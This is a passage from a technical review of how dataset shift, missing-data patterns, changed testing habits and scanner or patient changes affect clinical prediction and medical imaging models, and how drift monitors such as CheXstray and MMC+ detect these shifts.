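|---|---|---|
| Mostly low-risk people, as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 points |
| Nobody | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −4.0 points |

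In the top row, the model does better than one trained and tested with no missing values, which scored 0.663. Knowing which values are missing gives the model information about U that complete data on P can't provide.

When everyone is measured, the model ranks people as well as P allows, but the risks it predicts are far too high because it learned the risk at each value of P from people whom someone had a reason to measure. A hospital that tested every patient to improve its data would get this result.

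The model performs worst in the bottom row. It still gives unmeasured people a risk of about 20% or a little less, and measured people 44% on average, although both groups now have a true risk of 34%. The two errors nearly cancel, so a check on the overall number of predicted events would show only a modest problem. The ranking, however, is close to useless. Practically every measured person gets a higher predicted risk than every unmeasured one. Because the two groups have the same true risk, comparisons between them are no better than chance, and neither are comparisons between two unmeasured people. The AUROC stays at 0.663 only for the quarter of pairs in which both people were measured. The average over all pairs is therefore (0.663 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.541, which matches the simulated figure.

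Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, seemed to avoid this problem. Its AUROC was 0.663 with a random half missing. However, Groenwold's imputation used the outcome to help fill the gaps, apparently in the new data too, which a hospital can't do because it doesn't yet know the outcome. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) made a fairer comparison without the outcome. Indicators helped in some cases and did harm when missingness depended on the outcome, but every test assumed that the reasons for measuring stayed the same. One artificial dataset can show that the losses can be large, but not how large they would be in a real hospital.

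### What a monitor of missing rates would miss

In the bottom row of the table, Groenwold's formulas imply that about 52% of people have no measurement before the change and 50% have none after it, a PSI of roughly 0.001. That shift would be too small to trigger an alarm in a monitor that charts how often each input is missing, although the AUROC has fallen by 0.158.

The change would be visible in the recorded values. By the same formulas, the average recorded P falls from 0.62 to 0.50, and the share of recorded values in the lowest quarter of the range rises from 11% to 25%. With four equal-width bins, the PSI is 0.19. Similarly, a hospital's average lactate could fall because doctors had started to test healthier patients, and staff could easily mistake this for an improvement in patients' health. If blood pressures and heart rates haven't improved too, a change in testing is the more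 likely explanation.

Even this check would have failed if the decision to measure had depended only on U, because the recorded values of P would have looked the same before and after. The hospital would then have needed outcomes, or some other input related to whatever the doctors were reacting to.

The missing rate can stay the same while the mix of tested patients changes, which is a reason to monitor who gets a test as well as how many do. Suppose that 20% of patients have low blood pressure, and that doctors measure lactate in 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Overall, 24% of patients have a lactate result, and two-thirds of those have low blood pressure. If a new policy leads doctors to test 24% of patients regardless of blood pressure, the missing rate doesn't change, but only 20% of the tested patients have low blood pressure. A hospital could automate this check by fitting a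 model that uses the other inputs to predict whether a patient will get a lactate test. If that model's AUROC drops towards 0.5, doctors have stopped ordering the test for the old reasons.

Doctors order some tests as a set, so the results also tend to be missing for the same patients. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), cholesterol and triglycerides, one such pair, were each missing for 206 of 707 patients. If patients suddenly have one result without the other, that suggests a fault in the data, because doctors seldom order the two tests separately.

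### Missingness shift

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study the case in which the patients and their risks stay the same and only the pattern of missing data changes. They encountered this in vaccination records. At one American healthcare provider, 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a record of vaccination, but between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider never received a record of it.

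If 80% of the provider's patients were vaccinated, then about two-thirds of those without a record were vaccinated too. A model would learn the average risk for that mixed group. If the provider then adds a question about vaccination to its intake form, "no record" soon comes to mean "not vaccinated", and the old model underestimates those patients' risk. In this report's terms, this is concept shift, even though nobody's health has changed.

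The problem is that the record has no separate code for "unknown". Zhou and colleagues prove that with an indicator for each missing value, missingness shift becomes ordinary covariate shift, so the best model for the old data remains the best for the new. The proof requires that the gaps be unrelated to the patient or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. Groenwold's simulation violates this condition because the gaps depend on U and on P itself. An unmeasured person's risk rises from 20% to 34%, and the indicator can't prevent that. When doctors order hospital tests on suspicion, the gaps are more like those in Groenwold's simulation.

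Without indicators, the best linear model from the old data can do worse on the new data than a constant guess. Take two inputs, where the second equals −3 times the first plus noise, and an outcome equal to

3 × first + second + noise,

with every noise term and the first input having a variance of 1. The effects of the first input cancel, so the outcome has a variance of only 2, and guessing its average every time gives a mean squared error of 2. If the first input stops arriving and a program sends zeros in its place, nothing cancels the second input's swings any more. The model's error rises to 10. Larger coefficients make it as bad as one likes.

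Zhou and colleagues derive corrections that need no outcomes from the new setting, only the share of non-zero values in each column in the old and new settings. These worked well on artificial gaps in the data but did not help with a real shift between two eICU hospitals. A mortality model from one hospital had an AUROC of 0.593 at the other without correction, and 0.540 or 0.555 with it. The corrections also made performance worse in the reverse direction. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences between the hospitals' patients and to the fact that real gaps depend on the patient's condition. Both are normal in hospitals, so a correction that assumes otherwise is risky.

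### Clinical presence shift

Patterns of measurement over time can change in the same way as single gaps. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses "clinical presence" for the process by which staff decide what to measure and when. If that process changes while the patients do not, the distribution of recorded inputs changes (covariate shift), and the risk for a given set of recorded inputs can change as well (concept shift).

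The researchers also compared weekends with weekdays inside a single hospital. Among patients in the Boston database who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests. The researchers trained survival models on weekday patients, tested them on weekend patients, and compared the results with those of models trained on weekend patients. Ignoring the pattern of testing did not make a model transfer better, even though such a model had not learned the weekday pattern. The gap in overall ranking accuracy was 0.016 for a network that ignored the pattern and 0.011 for one that used it as an input. A third network, which also had to predict the timing and choice of the next tests, had a gap of 0.011 too.

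Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring clinical presence harms a model's ability to transfer. That conclusion is too strong for differences of 0.005 with standard deviations of about 0.01. It is safer to conclude that ignoring this information gave no protection in this test, and the shift between weekdays and weekends is small compared with a move to another hospital.

Pike found that adding the timing and frequency of measurements to a model trained on Boston patients improved its predictions for later Boston patients, but gave no clear benefit across 204 eICU hospitals. When he trained the model on eICU patients instead, the same additions helped in Boston and in other hospitals not used in training, even when he cut the training set to the size of the Boston one. This is probably because a model trained on many hospitals has to rely on the habits they share, rather than those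 of a single hospital.

### When the model changes what gets measured

A deployed model can change its own inputs. Groenwold gives the example of a family doctor who uses a cardiovascular risk model. In the training data, patients without a cholesterol test were mostly those whom a doctor had judged to be at low risk. Once the doctor knows that the model uses cholesterol, she may order the test for everyone, and a missing result is then no longer a sign of low risk. Groenwold expects this to happen more with a paper score chart, which lists its inputs, than with software that runs in the background.

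Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Presumably, patients in the training data who went a long time between tests tended to be stable. Staff at the bedside could not have noticed this failure because it consisted of missing alarms.

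Laboratory testing also increased after BEACON's alerts. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because patients with alerts tend to be sicker. But if the alerts do prompt tests, patients with high scores get fresh results, while patients with low scores go longer without them and their scores drift lower. A hospital that later retrained the model on these records would be training it partly on the effects of the model's own alerts. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a paper on bloodstream infections, warns that doctors' decisions may adapt to a model and change which data are missing.

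### Broken feeds, renamed codes and new record systems

Some values are missing because of technical faults rather than clinical decisions. A connection fails, or someone renames a code, and a value that a nurse recorded never reaches the model. Imputation then hides the fault. Suppose heart rates in a hospital average 85 with a standard deviation of 15, and the monitors on a ward with 10% of the patients stop sending data. If a program fills the gaps with 85, the hospital's average stays at 85 and the standard deviation falls only to 14.2. Every filled-in value passes a range check, even though some of those patients may have a heart rate of 150.

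The same fault is easy to detect, but only if the monitor reads the data before imputation. In a hospital with 62 admissions a day and heart rate normally missing for 1% of them, about one patient every two days lacks a value. If the ward's feed went down, about seven patients a day would lack one. An alarm set to go off at four or more a day would detect the failure on the first day about nine times in ten, and would give a false alarm less than once in eight months.

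Carrying the last value forward hides a failure for longer, because each patient's value still looks plausible as it goes out of date. It is better to chart the age of the latest measurement. In Pike's experiments, deleting the final 12 hours of data did more harm than deleting the same number of measurements at random. The harm was over four times as large for the model that used observation patterns as for the one that used only values and trends.

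The 2008 replacement of the Boston record system was the extreme case because every code changed. Nestor and colleagues gave their models three inputs for each code: the value carried forward, an indicator, and the time since the last measurement. The 0.29 fall in AUROC mentioned earlier was for a random forest. The table shows the largest fall from the first test year for each of the four types of mortality model, with the original codes and with grouped ones.

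| Model | Original codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of these models did not recover quickly, even though they were retrained every year on all earlier data, because years of records under the old codes outweighed the few under the new ones. GRU-D, a network built to handle missing values by giving old measurements less weight, began to recover after about two years. Grouping the codes requires someone to draw up the groups by hand and to know that the codes are about to change.

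An ordinary test, which shuffles the years together before splitting the data, would have missed the problem. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on that test but averaged only 0.76 when it was trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

A technical fault usually starts at a specific minute and affects sick and healthy patients alike. A change in doctors' habits, like the falls in BNP and D-dimer testing in Toronto, is more likely to affect some patients more than others. The remedy depends on which has happened, because a hospital can repair a data feed but would have to retrain the model if doctors' habits changed.

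### Is a new pattern of gaps extrapolation?

Whether a missing value makes the model extrapolate depends on whether the model receives the pattern of missing values as an input. Suppose every training patient had a recorded heart rate. If the model has an indicator for missing heart rates, the indicator was 0 for all of them, so a patient with a 1 is outside the training range, and the training data couldn't have determined the indicator's coefficient. Without an indicator, the program fills in a value such as 85, which puts the patient in the middle of the training data. By the definition used here, the model isn't extrapolating, and a detector based on distance wouldn't flag the patient. The prediction is still worse than usual because it uses a heart rate that nobody measured.

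Counting unseen patterns of missing values is useful when a model has a handful of inputs, but it doesn't work for large models. With 91 inputs there are more than 10²⁷ possible patterns, so a new patient may well have one that no training patient had, just as nearly every patient is outside the convex hull of the training data. Some researchers fit a separate model to each pattern, and Tsvetanova and colleagues note that a pattern may have too few patients for this. A minimum number of training patients per pattern is then a natural limit on where to trust the model.

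A hospital can prepare a model for missing values by deleting values from old records and retraining, whereas it can't create records of 95-year-olds from those of 60-year-olds. When Pike deleted some of the measurements in eICU data, the advantage of using observation patterns disappeared, and retraining on equally sparse records restored it. This method suits a broken feed or a discontinued test, where the new gaps don't depend on how ill the patient is.

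Deleting old data doesn't help when a hospital starts to measure something more often. If it begins to measure lactate in everyone, it will get results from patients whom no doctor would have tested before. The training data include similar patients and similar lactate values, but no patient of that kind with a lactate result, so the model is extrapolating for them even if every value is normal. The hospital could withhold the new results from the model for patients who would not have been tested under the old habits, but it would first have to identify those patients.

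## Images and scanners

The chest X-ray model that Kore and colleagues studied takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so its inputs are 50,176 brightness values. Pixels are harder to monitor individually than heart rates because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, and most pixels change if a patient stands slightly further to the left. With a Bonferroni correction, a single pixel would also need a p-value below one in a million to count as changed. Hospitals therefore monitor the data stored with each scan, a compressed representation of the image, the model's outputs, or some combination.

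### Four ways to monitor a stream of scans

Scanners save images in the DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) format, which stores descriptive fields, or metadata, alongside the pixels. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) monitors these fields for chest X-rays, including the patient's age and sex, the view, the device manufacturer, the X-ray exposure and the image resolution. MRI metadata also include the type and timing of the scan sequence and the reconstruction settings. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) uses these to model differences between scanners.

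An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a compressed representation. Similar images should get similar numbers, so a hospital can compare one month's images with another's using a multivariate test such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The prediction model's outputs are a much shorter list, often one probability for each finding. A combined detector either joins the two lists or calculates a distance for each and merges the distances into one score.

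*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) introduced names for changes that a hospital would want to tell apart. Population shift is a change in the patients' characteristics, such as age or sex, and acquisition shift is a change in how the images are made, such as a new scanner or protocol. Prevalence shift is another name for label shift, a change in how common the outcome is.

| Change | Metadata | Image representation | Model's outputs |
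|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Detectable if the device field changes | Usually detectable | Detectable only if predictions change |
| New protocol | Detectable if a field records the setting | Detectable if the appearance changes | Detectable only if predictions change |
| Different ages or sexes | Directly detectable | Detectable with enough images and a suitable encoder | Often missed |
| More of a known disease | Missed | Often missed | Usually detectable |
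| New disease | Missed, unless it also changes who gets scanned or how | Detectable if it alters the image enough | Detectable if it resembles a known finding |

A software update can alter every image without changing any monitored metadata field, which is one reason to monitor the images too.

### CheXstray: many distances in one score

Monitoring every field separately would give a radiology department dozens of charts, so CheXstray combines the results. Every day it compares the last 30 days of scans with a reference set, using the KS statistic for continuous values and a chi-square statistic for categories such as sex. Sample size affects both statistics, so the program draws 2,500 scans from the window with replacement, calculates the statistics, repeats this 20 times and averages the results.

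A KS statistic can't exceed 1, while a chi-square statistic has no upper limit, so adding them directly would let the larger numbers dominate. For each field i, the program therefore standardises the distance dᵢ with its mean ζᵢ and standard deviation ηᵢ in normal windows, and adds up the results with weights αᵢ:

score = Σ αᵢ (dᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ.

CheXstray reverses the sign of its score, so the score falls as the data drift. Each field's weight in the score is the absolute correlation between that field's distance and the model's AUROC in past windows with known diagnoses. AUROC barely varies in normal windows, so Soin and colleagues made it vary by adding images that the model had classified badly.

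One test of the score used a year of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The model was trained on frontal views, and adding side views lowered its AUROC from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the score to about −4. With side views only, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. However, a simple check of the view field would have detected the side views without the score.

Another test added three children's X-rays for every adult one and gave the detector no metadata. The score dropped sharply, but the AUROC for pneumonia dropped less, probably because pneumonia looks similar enough in children and adults. The detector had correctly detected unfamiliar patients, but the model still worked on them to some extent.

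The main test is less convincing. The researchers replaced ordinary images with hard ones, meaning images of sick patients that the model scored low and healthy patients that it scored high, and the drift score fell along with the AUROC. But choosing images by the model's scores necessarily changes the distribution of those scores, and the researchers had used the same kind of hard images to set the weights. A real fall in accuracy may not change the distribution in this way.

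### COVID-19 in the Ontario X-rays

Kore and colleagues studied a naturally occurring change in 239,235 frontal chest radiographs of 78,542 adults. The images were taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers' model detects 14 findings, and a program extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports. One detector applied MMD to 512 numbers from an autoencoder, another to the model's 14 outputs, and a third to both combined.

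The pandemic test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two. The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. It could flag the end because the reference period moved forward with time and by then included patients from the wave itself. In the spring of 2020, a new pattern of lung damage appeared and patients with other illnesses stayed away. The alarm doesn't show which of these changes the detector responded to.

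The AUROC stayed level throughout, but it was an average over 14 findings. If the AUROC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the others didn't change, the average would fall by only 0.01. In the study's simulated shifts between hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings changed more but were also noisier.

The researchers then artificially changed the mix of patients in samples of 4,000 images. A "5% increase" in a group means they replaced 5% of the recent sample with images from that group. The shares in the last column follow from this definition.

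| Group | Usual share | Increase the combined detector needed | Share after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Aged 65 or over | 62% | 30% | 73% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Men | about 50% (assumed) | 40% | 70% |

The detector seems six times as sensitive to young patients as to old ones, but part of the difference comes from the definition. The young group grew by about 5 percentage points and the old group by 11, because many of the replaced images already showed patients over 65. Kore and colleagues leave the cause of the remaining difference open. Rarity doesn't explain it, since the detectors were better at detecting extra inpatients than extra outpatients, who make up only 19% of the total.

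With 500 images per sample, the detector never found the increase in men, even when the researchers replaced half the sample. With 4,000, it found the increase once they replaced 40%. The study's images accumulated at about 4,000 a month, so a smaller hospital might wait much longer for a sample of that size. Metadata would reveal the change far sooner, so X-ray images are a poor way to monitor something a hospital already records. With two samples of 4,000, a change of just over 2 percentage points in the recorded share of men is significant at the 5% level, whereas the image detector needed a change of about 20 points.

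The study doesn't show how well these detectors recognise new equipment. The researchers kept only images from the ten most common devices, which had taken about 98% of the total, and did not simulate a change of scanner.

### MMC+ and the heart that looked too large

Citing Kore and colleagues' results, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, accept that a drift score can be a poor substitute for measuring performance. Their MMC+ revises CheXstray's method. A ready-made encoder called MedImageInsight turns each image into 1,024 numbers, so a hospital no longer has to train its own. For continuous values, MMC+ uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For categories it uses the Hellinger distance,

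H = √(1 − Σ √(pⱼqⱼ)),

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of category j in the two samples. If a department has one scanner and a new one takes over 10% of its images, H is about 0.23. The PSI would be infinite.

MMC+ also subtracts the distance between two random samples of the reference data, each the size of the recent window, so that small samples don't look like drift. Metadata, image representation and outputs each get a third of the weight, and a higher score now means more drift. The alarm threshold of 10 comes from Cantelli's inequality, under which any quantity has at most a 1 in (1 + k²) chance of being k or more standard deviations above its mean. Setting that limit to 1% gives k = √99, or about 10, whereas a threshold of 2.3 would be enough for a normal distribution.

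Such a high threshold can miss a change in a single component. If only the metadata change, they have to be 30 standard deviations above normal to bring the total to 10. If only the device field changes, and it is one of ten equally weighted fields, it has to be 300 standard deviations above normal. A hospital that combines its distances should still check each one separately.

Merkow and colleagues tested MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021, using the last three months of 2019 as the reference. The MMC+ score rose steeply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high through June 2021. The next table gives the share of 30-day windows in which the AUROC for a finding stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

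| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more | What happened to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Improved from May 2020 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% | Improved slightly |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 85% | 81% | Moved in both directions |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% | Fluctuated widely from the start |

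A high score therefore meant that performance had become less predictable, but not necessarily worse, since some of the unusual AUROCs were higher than normal. Even when the score was low, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was outside its normal range in 29% of windows.

This evidence comes from one event, the start of the pandemic. Every window with a score below 10 ended before the second week of April 2020, and every later window scored above 10, so the table in effect compares performance before and after the pandemic began. The absence of false alarms before the state of emergency on 10 March 2020 is also weak evidence. It rests on 234 overlapping windows, of which only 69 end in 2020. The others come from the months used to train the model or to set the score's scale.

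That scale rests on three months of data, which contain only three 30-day windows that don't overlap. The weights within the metadata rest on the same data and again depend on correlations with AUROC. Soin and colleagues had warned that normal windows are often unsuitable for this purpose, because performance in them is uniformly good.

The metadata showed a change in the mix of X-ray views that probably explains the heart result. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back (an AP view) or from back to front (PA). The heart looks larger in an AP view because it is further from the detector and the beam spreads out. AP views made up less than 20% of the images before the pandemic and more than 40% by mid-2020. The model's ability to recognise an enlarged heart fell over the same period.

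This may not be extrapolation, because the 12,478 training images came from the same hospital in 2019 and so probably included about 2,000 AP views. If the model scores hearts in AP views too high, it will rank some healthy AP patients above PA patients with enlarged hearts. When the share of AP views rises from 20% to 40% among both healthy patients and those with enlarged hearts, comparisons between a healthy AP patient and a PA patient with an enlarged heart go from 16% to 24% of the total. The AUROC can then fall even if the model ranks patients within each view as well as before. Calculating the AUROC separately for AP and PA views would test this.

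Merkow and colleagues also show that choosing a new reference, from the last three months of 2020, brings the score back to normal. This resets the monitor but doesn't improve the model, whose AUROC for an enlarged heart was still low. They recommend auditing the model, and changing it if necessary, before changing the reference.

### New scanner or new patients?

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A hospital can recalibrate a model's outputs if a disease has become more common, but the same correction can do harm if a new scanner has changed the images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues propose a way to tell these cases apart without knowing the diagnoses.

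The method first tests the outputs and the image representation for any shift. If it finds one, it estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference images to match. For example, if pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 20%, the method builds a reference sample in which 20% of patients have pneumonia and compares the images again. If the difference disappears, the change in prevalence caused it. Otherwise, the images themselves have changed, and a further test on the outputs checks whether prevalence changed too.

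The researchers simulated shifts by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, it identified 89% of acquisition shifts.

These experiments also show why a hospital needs more than one detector. Tests on the outputs found only 25% of the scanner shifts in 250 mammography examinations, while tests on the image representation found at least 80% with every trained encoder. On chest X-rays, tests on the outputs found fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. However, tests on the image representation found fewer than half of the prevalence shifts.

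The low figure for women seems to conflict with the results of Kore and colleagues, whose output detector was nearly as sensitive as their combined one. But their model has 14 outputs, which carry more information about a patient than a single probability of pneumonia. The encoder also matters. Encoders trained on unlabelled images, including one trained on everyday photographs, found 85% of the changes in sex with only 250 images. The two studies tested shifts of different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but Kore and colleagues' autoencoder may have been a weak choice.

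Roschewitz and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new scanner from new patients, because both change the images without necessarily changing the prevalence, so they suggest adding metadata. If a department replaces one of two scanners that receive similar patients, the other can serve as a control. A change only on the new scanner suggests that the equipment is the cause, while a change on both suggests that the patients have changed. The comparison fails if the scanners receive different patients, as they often do. At Massachusetts General, portable machines took 28% of the images in the reference period and 51% afterwards, while the share of inpatients rose from 14% to 28%. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the device field partly reflects how sick the patients are.

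The shape of the change in a model's representations may also help show whether the scanner or the patients changed. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used data designed to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the tissue on the slide. When the researchers plotted the representations, each scanner's images formed a cloud of similar shape in a different place, as if the scanner had added a nearly constant amount to every image's representation. New patients would more often move some images and leave others where they were. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports results consistent with such an offset in images of blood cells, and corrects it by standardising the representation again for the new data. If the patients had changed instead, that correction could erase a real difference between them,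 so a hospital should establish the cause first.

When researchers have correct answers from both settings, they can divide a loss of accuracy among its causes. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues did this in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) for a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI scans, using 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven experts. They trained classifiers to estimate how much the images and the experts' outlining had each changed, then reweighted the data so that only one changed at a time.

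When the model moved to a new centre, an estimated 6.5 percentage points of lost overlap with the experts' outlines came from the images and 2.6 from the outlining. When it moved to a different expert, the estimates were 1.6 for the images and 7.4 for the outlining. The standard deviations are at least as large as the effects, and the analysis has no separate term for a change in patients. But it shows that a model can seem to get worse because a different expert drew the outlines it is compared with.

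### Monitoring in daily use

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* treats monitoring as an ongoing task for the institution that uses the AI. *State of the AI* describes how the Mayo Clinic does this for 17 programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of these programs outline organs or process images rather than predict outcomes, but their inputs change in the same ways as those of prediction models. The monitoring system sends an alert when a category appears for the first time, such as a new scanner model, or when a continuous value falls outside the range seen before.

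One program, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, began to fail more often in 2024. Each time, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, and their median time rose from 19 minutes to 44. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but an annual review traced many of the failures to new photon-counting CT scanners. The metadata showed that the cause was images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and very thin slices, which these scanners often produce, rather than the scanner model itself. The clinic stopped sending the program such images and began work on a new model. Staff could notice these failures because the program returned nothing, whereas a program that shrank every image to a standard size would have returned an answer.

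The simplest monitor at the Mayo Clinic counts how often each program runs. The weekly count for a program that maps nerve fibres fell to zero because someone had changed the description of an MRI series and the routing software no longer recognised it. The renamed heart-rate code in Boston was the same kind of fault. No test on the images could have found the MRI fault, because no images arrived.

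Checks on single images are useful too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day. When the share of unusual images rose from 0–1% to 2–4%, a CUSUM chart detected the change within a day, while a chart that treated each day separately performed worse. In a similar test, images of children made up 3–5% of a stream of otherwise adult images. The method detected that shift too, but raised several false alarms beforehand.

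*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the use of squared Mahalanobis distance to identify unusual chest X-rays at one British hospital trust. The researchers flagged 78 of 898 images. Among the 66 flagged images that the paper categorises, 43 had poor positioning, 16 showed implants or other devices, and 12 had artefacts, with some images in more than one group. A radiographer could correct or explain most of these problems, and none of the three categories is a new disease.

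The number of flagged images means little, however, because the threshold was the 90th percentile of the distances in the same data and would have flagged nearly 10% of almost any collection. The paper also doesn't report how common the same problems were among the unflagged images.

### Is a distant image an extrapolation?

An image can be far from the training images in a learned representation without being outside the support of the diagnostic model's training data in a way that affects its predictions. The representation usually comes from a different network, which may respond to features that the diagnostic model ignores. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found that encoders performed close to chance in a test of retrieving related CT scans. The paper attributes this to the scanner, the protocol and the region scanned,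 which can dominate the distances, so that a scan's nearest neighbour shares its equipment rather than its disease. With such an encoder, a harmless change of scanner could produce a larger distance than a disease absent from the diagnostic model's training data.

A monitor can also miss extrapolation, because an encoder discards detail. If a radiograph 40 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.8 mm and a 5 mm nodule is about three pixels across. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild the whole image, and losing so small an area barely increases its error, so the nodule may leave almost no trace in the 512 numbers that encode the image. A diagnostic model that works at full resolution could then be extrapolating on a new kind of nodule without the monitor detecting it.

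Measuring distance in the diagnostic model's own internal representation would better reflect what the model responds to. Roschewitz and colleagues found this representation worse at detecting changes in patients' sex, which counts against it as a general drift detector. But if sex makes no difference to the diagnosis, ignoring it is an advantage when measuring extrapolation. The model may also fail to register what is new, however. A network that has learned only to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs can give an unfamiliar disease almost the same internal values as pneumonia, and the distance will then be small because the model does not distinguish the two diseases.

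The evidence on whether distances predict errors is mixed. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, a simple classifier could identify the scanner from the representations of all 11 encoders, but how well it did so had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much accuracy an encoder lost on other datasets. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) found that, in heart ultrasound, measured image features accounted for 57% of the variation in how much accuracy a model lost between groups of images from different manufacturers. But manufacturer information was available for only three datasets, and the differences between manufacturers largely reflected differences between the datasets.

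Like the PSI and the KS statistic, a distance between two months of images also rises when familiar patients become more common. The doubling of AP views in Boston would produce a large distance even if the model had been trained on thousands of them. A hospital could instead measure the distance from each new image to its nearest training images, but it should first check, using images with known diagnoses from several scanners, whether the model makes more errors as that distance grows. If it doesn't, a large distance is no reason to distrust the diagnosis.

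## When a shift in inputs means worse predictions

A hospital that treats an alarm about its inputs as a warning about its patients relies on an argument with four steps:

1. The monitored inputs have changed.
2. The change puts more patients outside the support of the training data.
3. The model makes larger errors for those patients.
4. Therefore, patients' care is at greater risk.

Each step can fail even when the one before it holds. Predictions can also get worse while every patient is still within the support, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model still works.

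### Alarms about things the model ignores

A well-designed test rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but a real change may have no effect on the predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested this with two public chest X-ray classifiers and five findings, such as an enlarged heart. They altered 2,000 images using ten kinds of change, including brightness, blur and rotation, each at three strengths.

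One monitor applied MMD to a summary of the 1,024 internal values that each network computes before its last layer. Another applied MMD to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised alarms in 3% to 7% of tests.

The researchers then built changes that could not affect the predictions. The last layer computes

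z = Wh + b,

where h is the list of internal values, W and b are fixed weights, and z is the list of logits. Any change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves every logit as it was. For example, if a logit equals 2h₁ − h₂, raising h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 2 changes nothing. Each classifier had 1,013 independent directions like this, in which the internal values could move without affecting any output. The researchers moved them by three different amounts in each classifier. The monitor of internal values detected all six changes and the logit monitor detected none. These changes were no larger than the ones that ordinary image alterations could cause.

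In the median case, about 87% of the change that the image alterations made to the model's internal values, measured by squared length, was in directions that do not affect the five logits. The remaining 13% was about 26 times the share expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations did affect the predictions.

Monitoring the logits isn't always better. The researchers also changed all the predicted risks by adding the same amount to every logit. In the two main classifiers, the monitor of internal values detected five of six such changes and the logit monitor detected three. In two other networks, the logit monitor detected all four of the larger changes, while the monitor of internal values detected none of the six.

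Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of a shift predicts the size of the harm. They fitted a simple rule to nine kinds of alteration in one classifier and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. The table gives the rule's error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 mean the monitor helped.

| Monitored quantity | Harm to Brier score | Harm to calibration | Harm to AUROC |
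|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Logits (MMD) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Internal values (MMD) | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 |

The best predictor of harm therefore depended on the measure of performance. The average predicted probability can change substantially without changing how patients are ranked, which may be why it predicted harm to AUROC poorly. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration.

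Only the Brier comparison was part of the original plan. The alterations were artificial and involved no new patients or diseases. The two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the preset minimum of 0.75. In the two other networks, which exceeded 0.75, the monitors of internal values did help predict a worse Brier score, so the ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere. The result for changes that cannot affect the outputs is more secure, because it follows from the algebra of the last layer.

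### Large drift with better ranking

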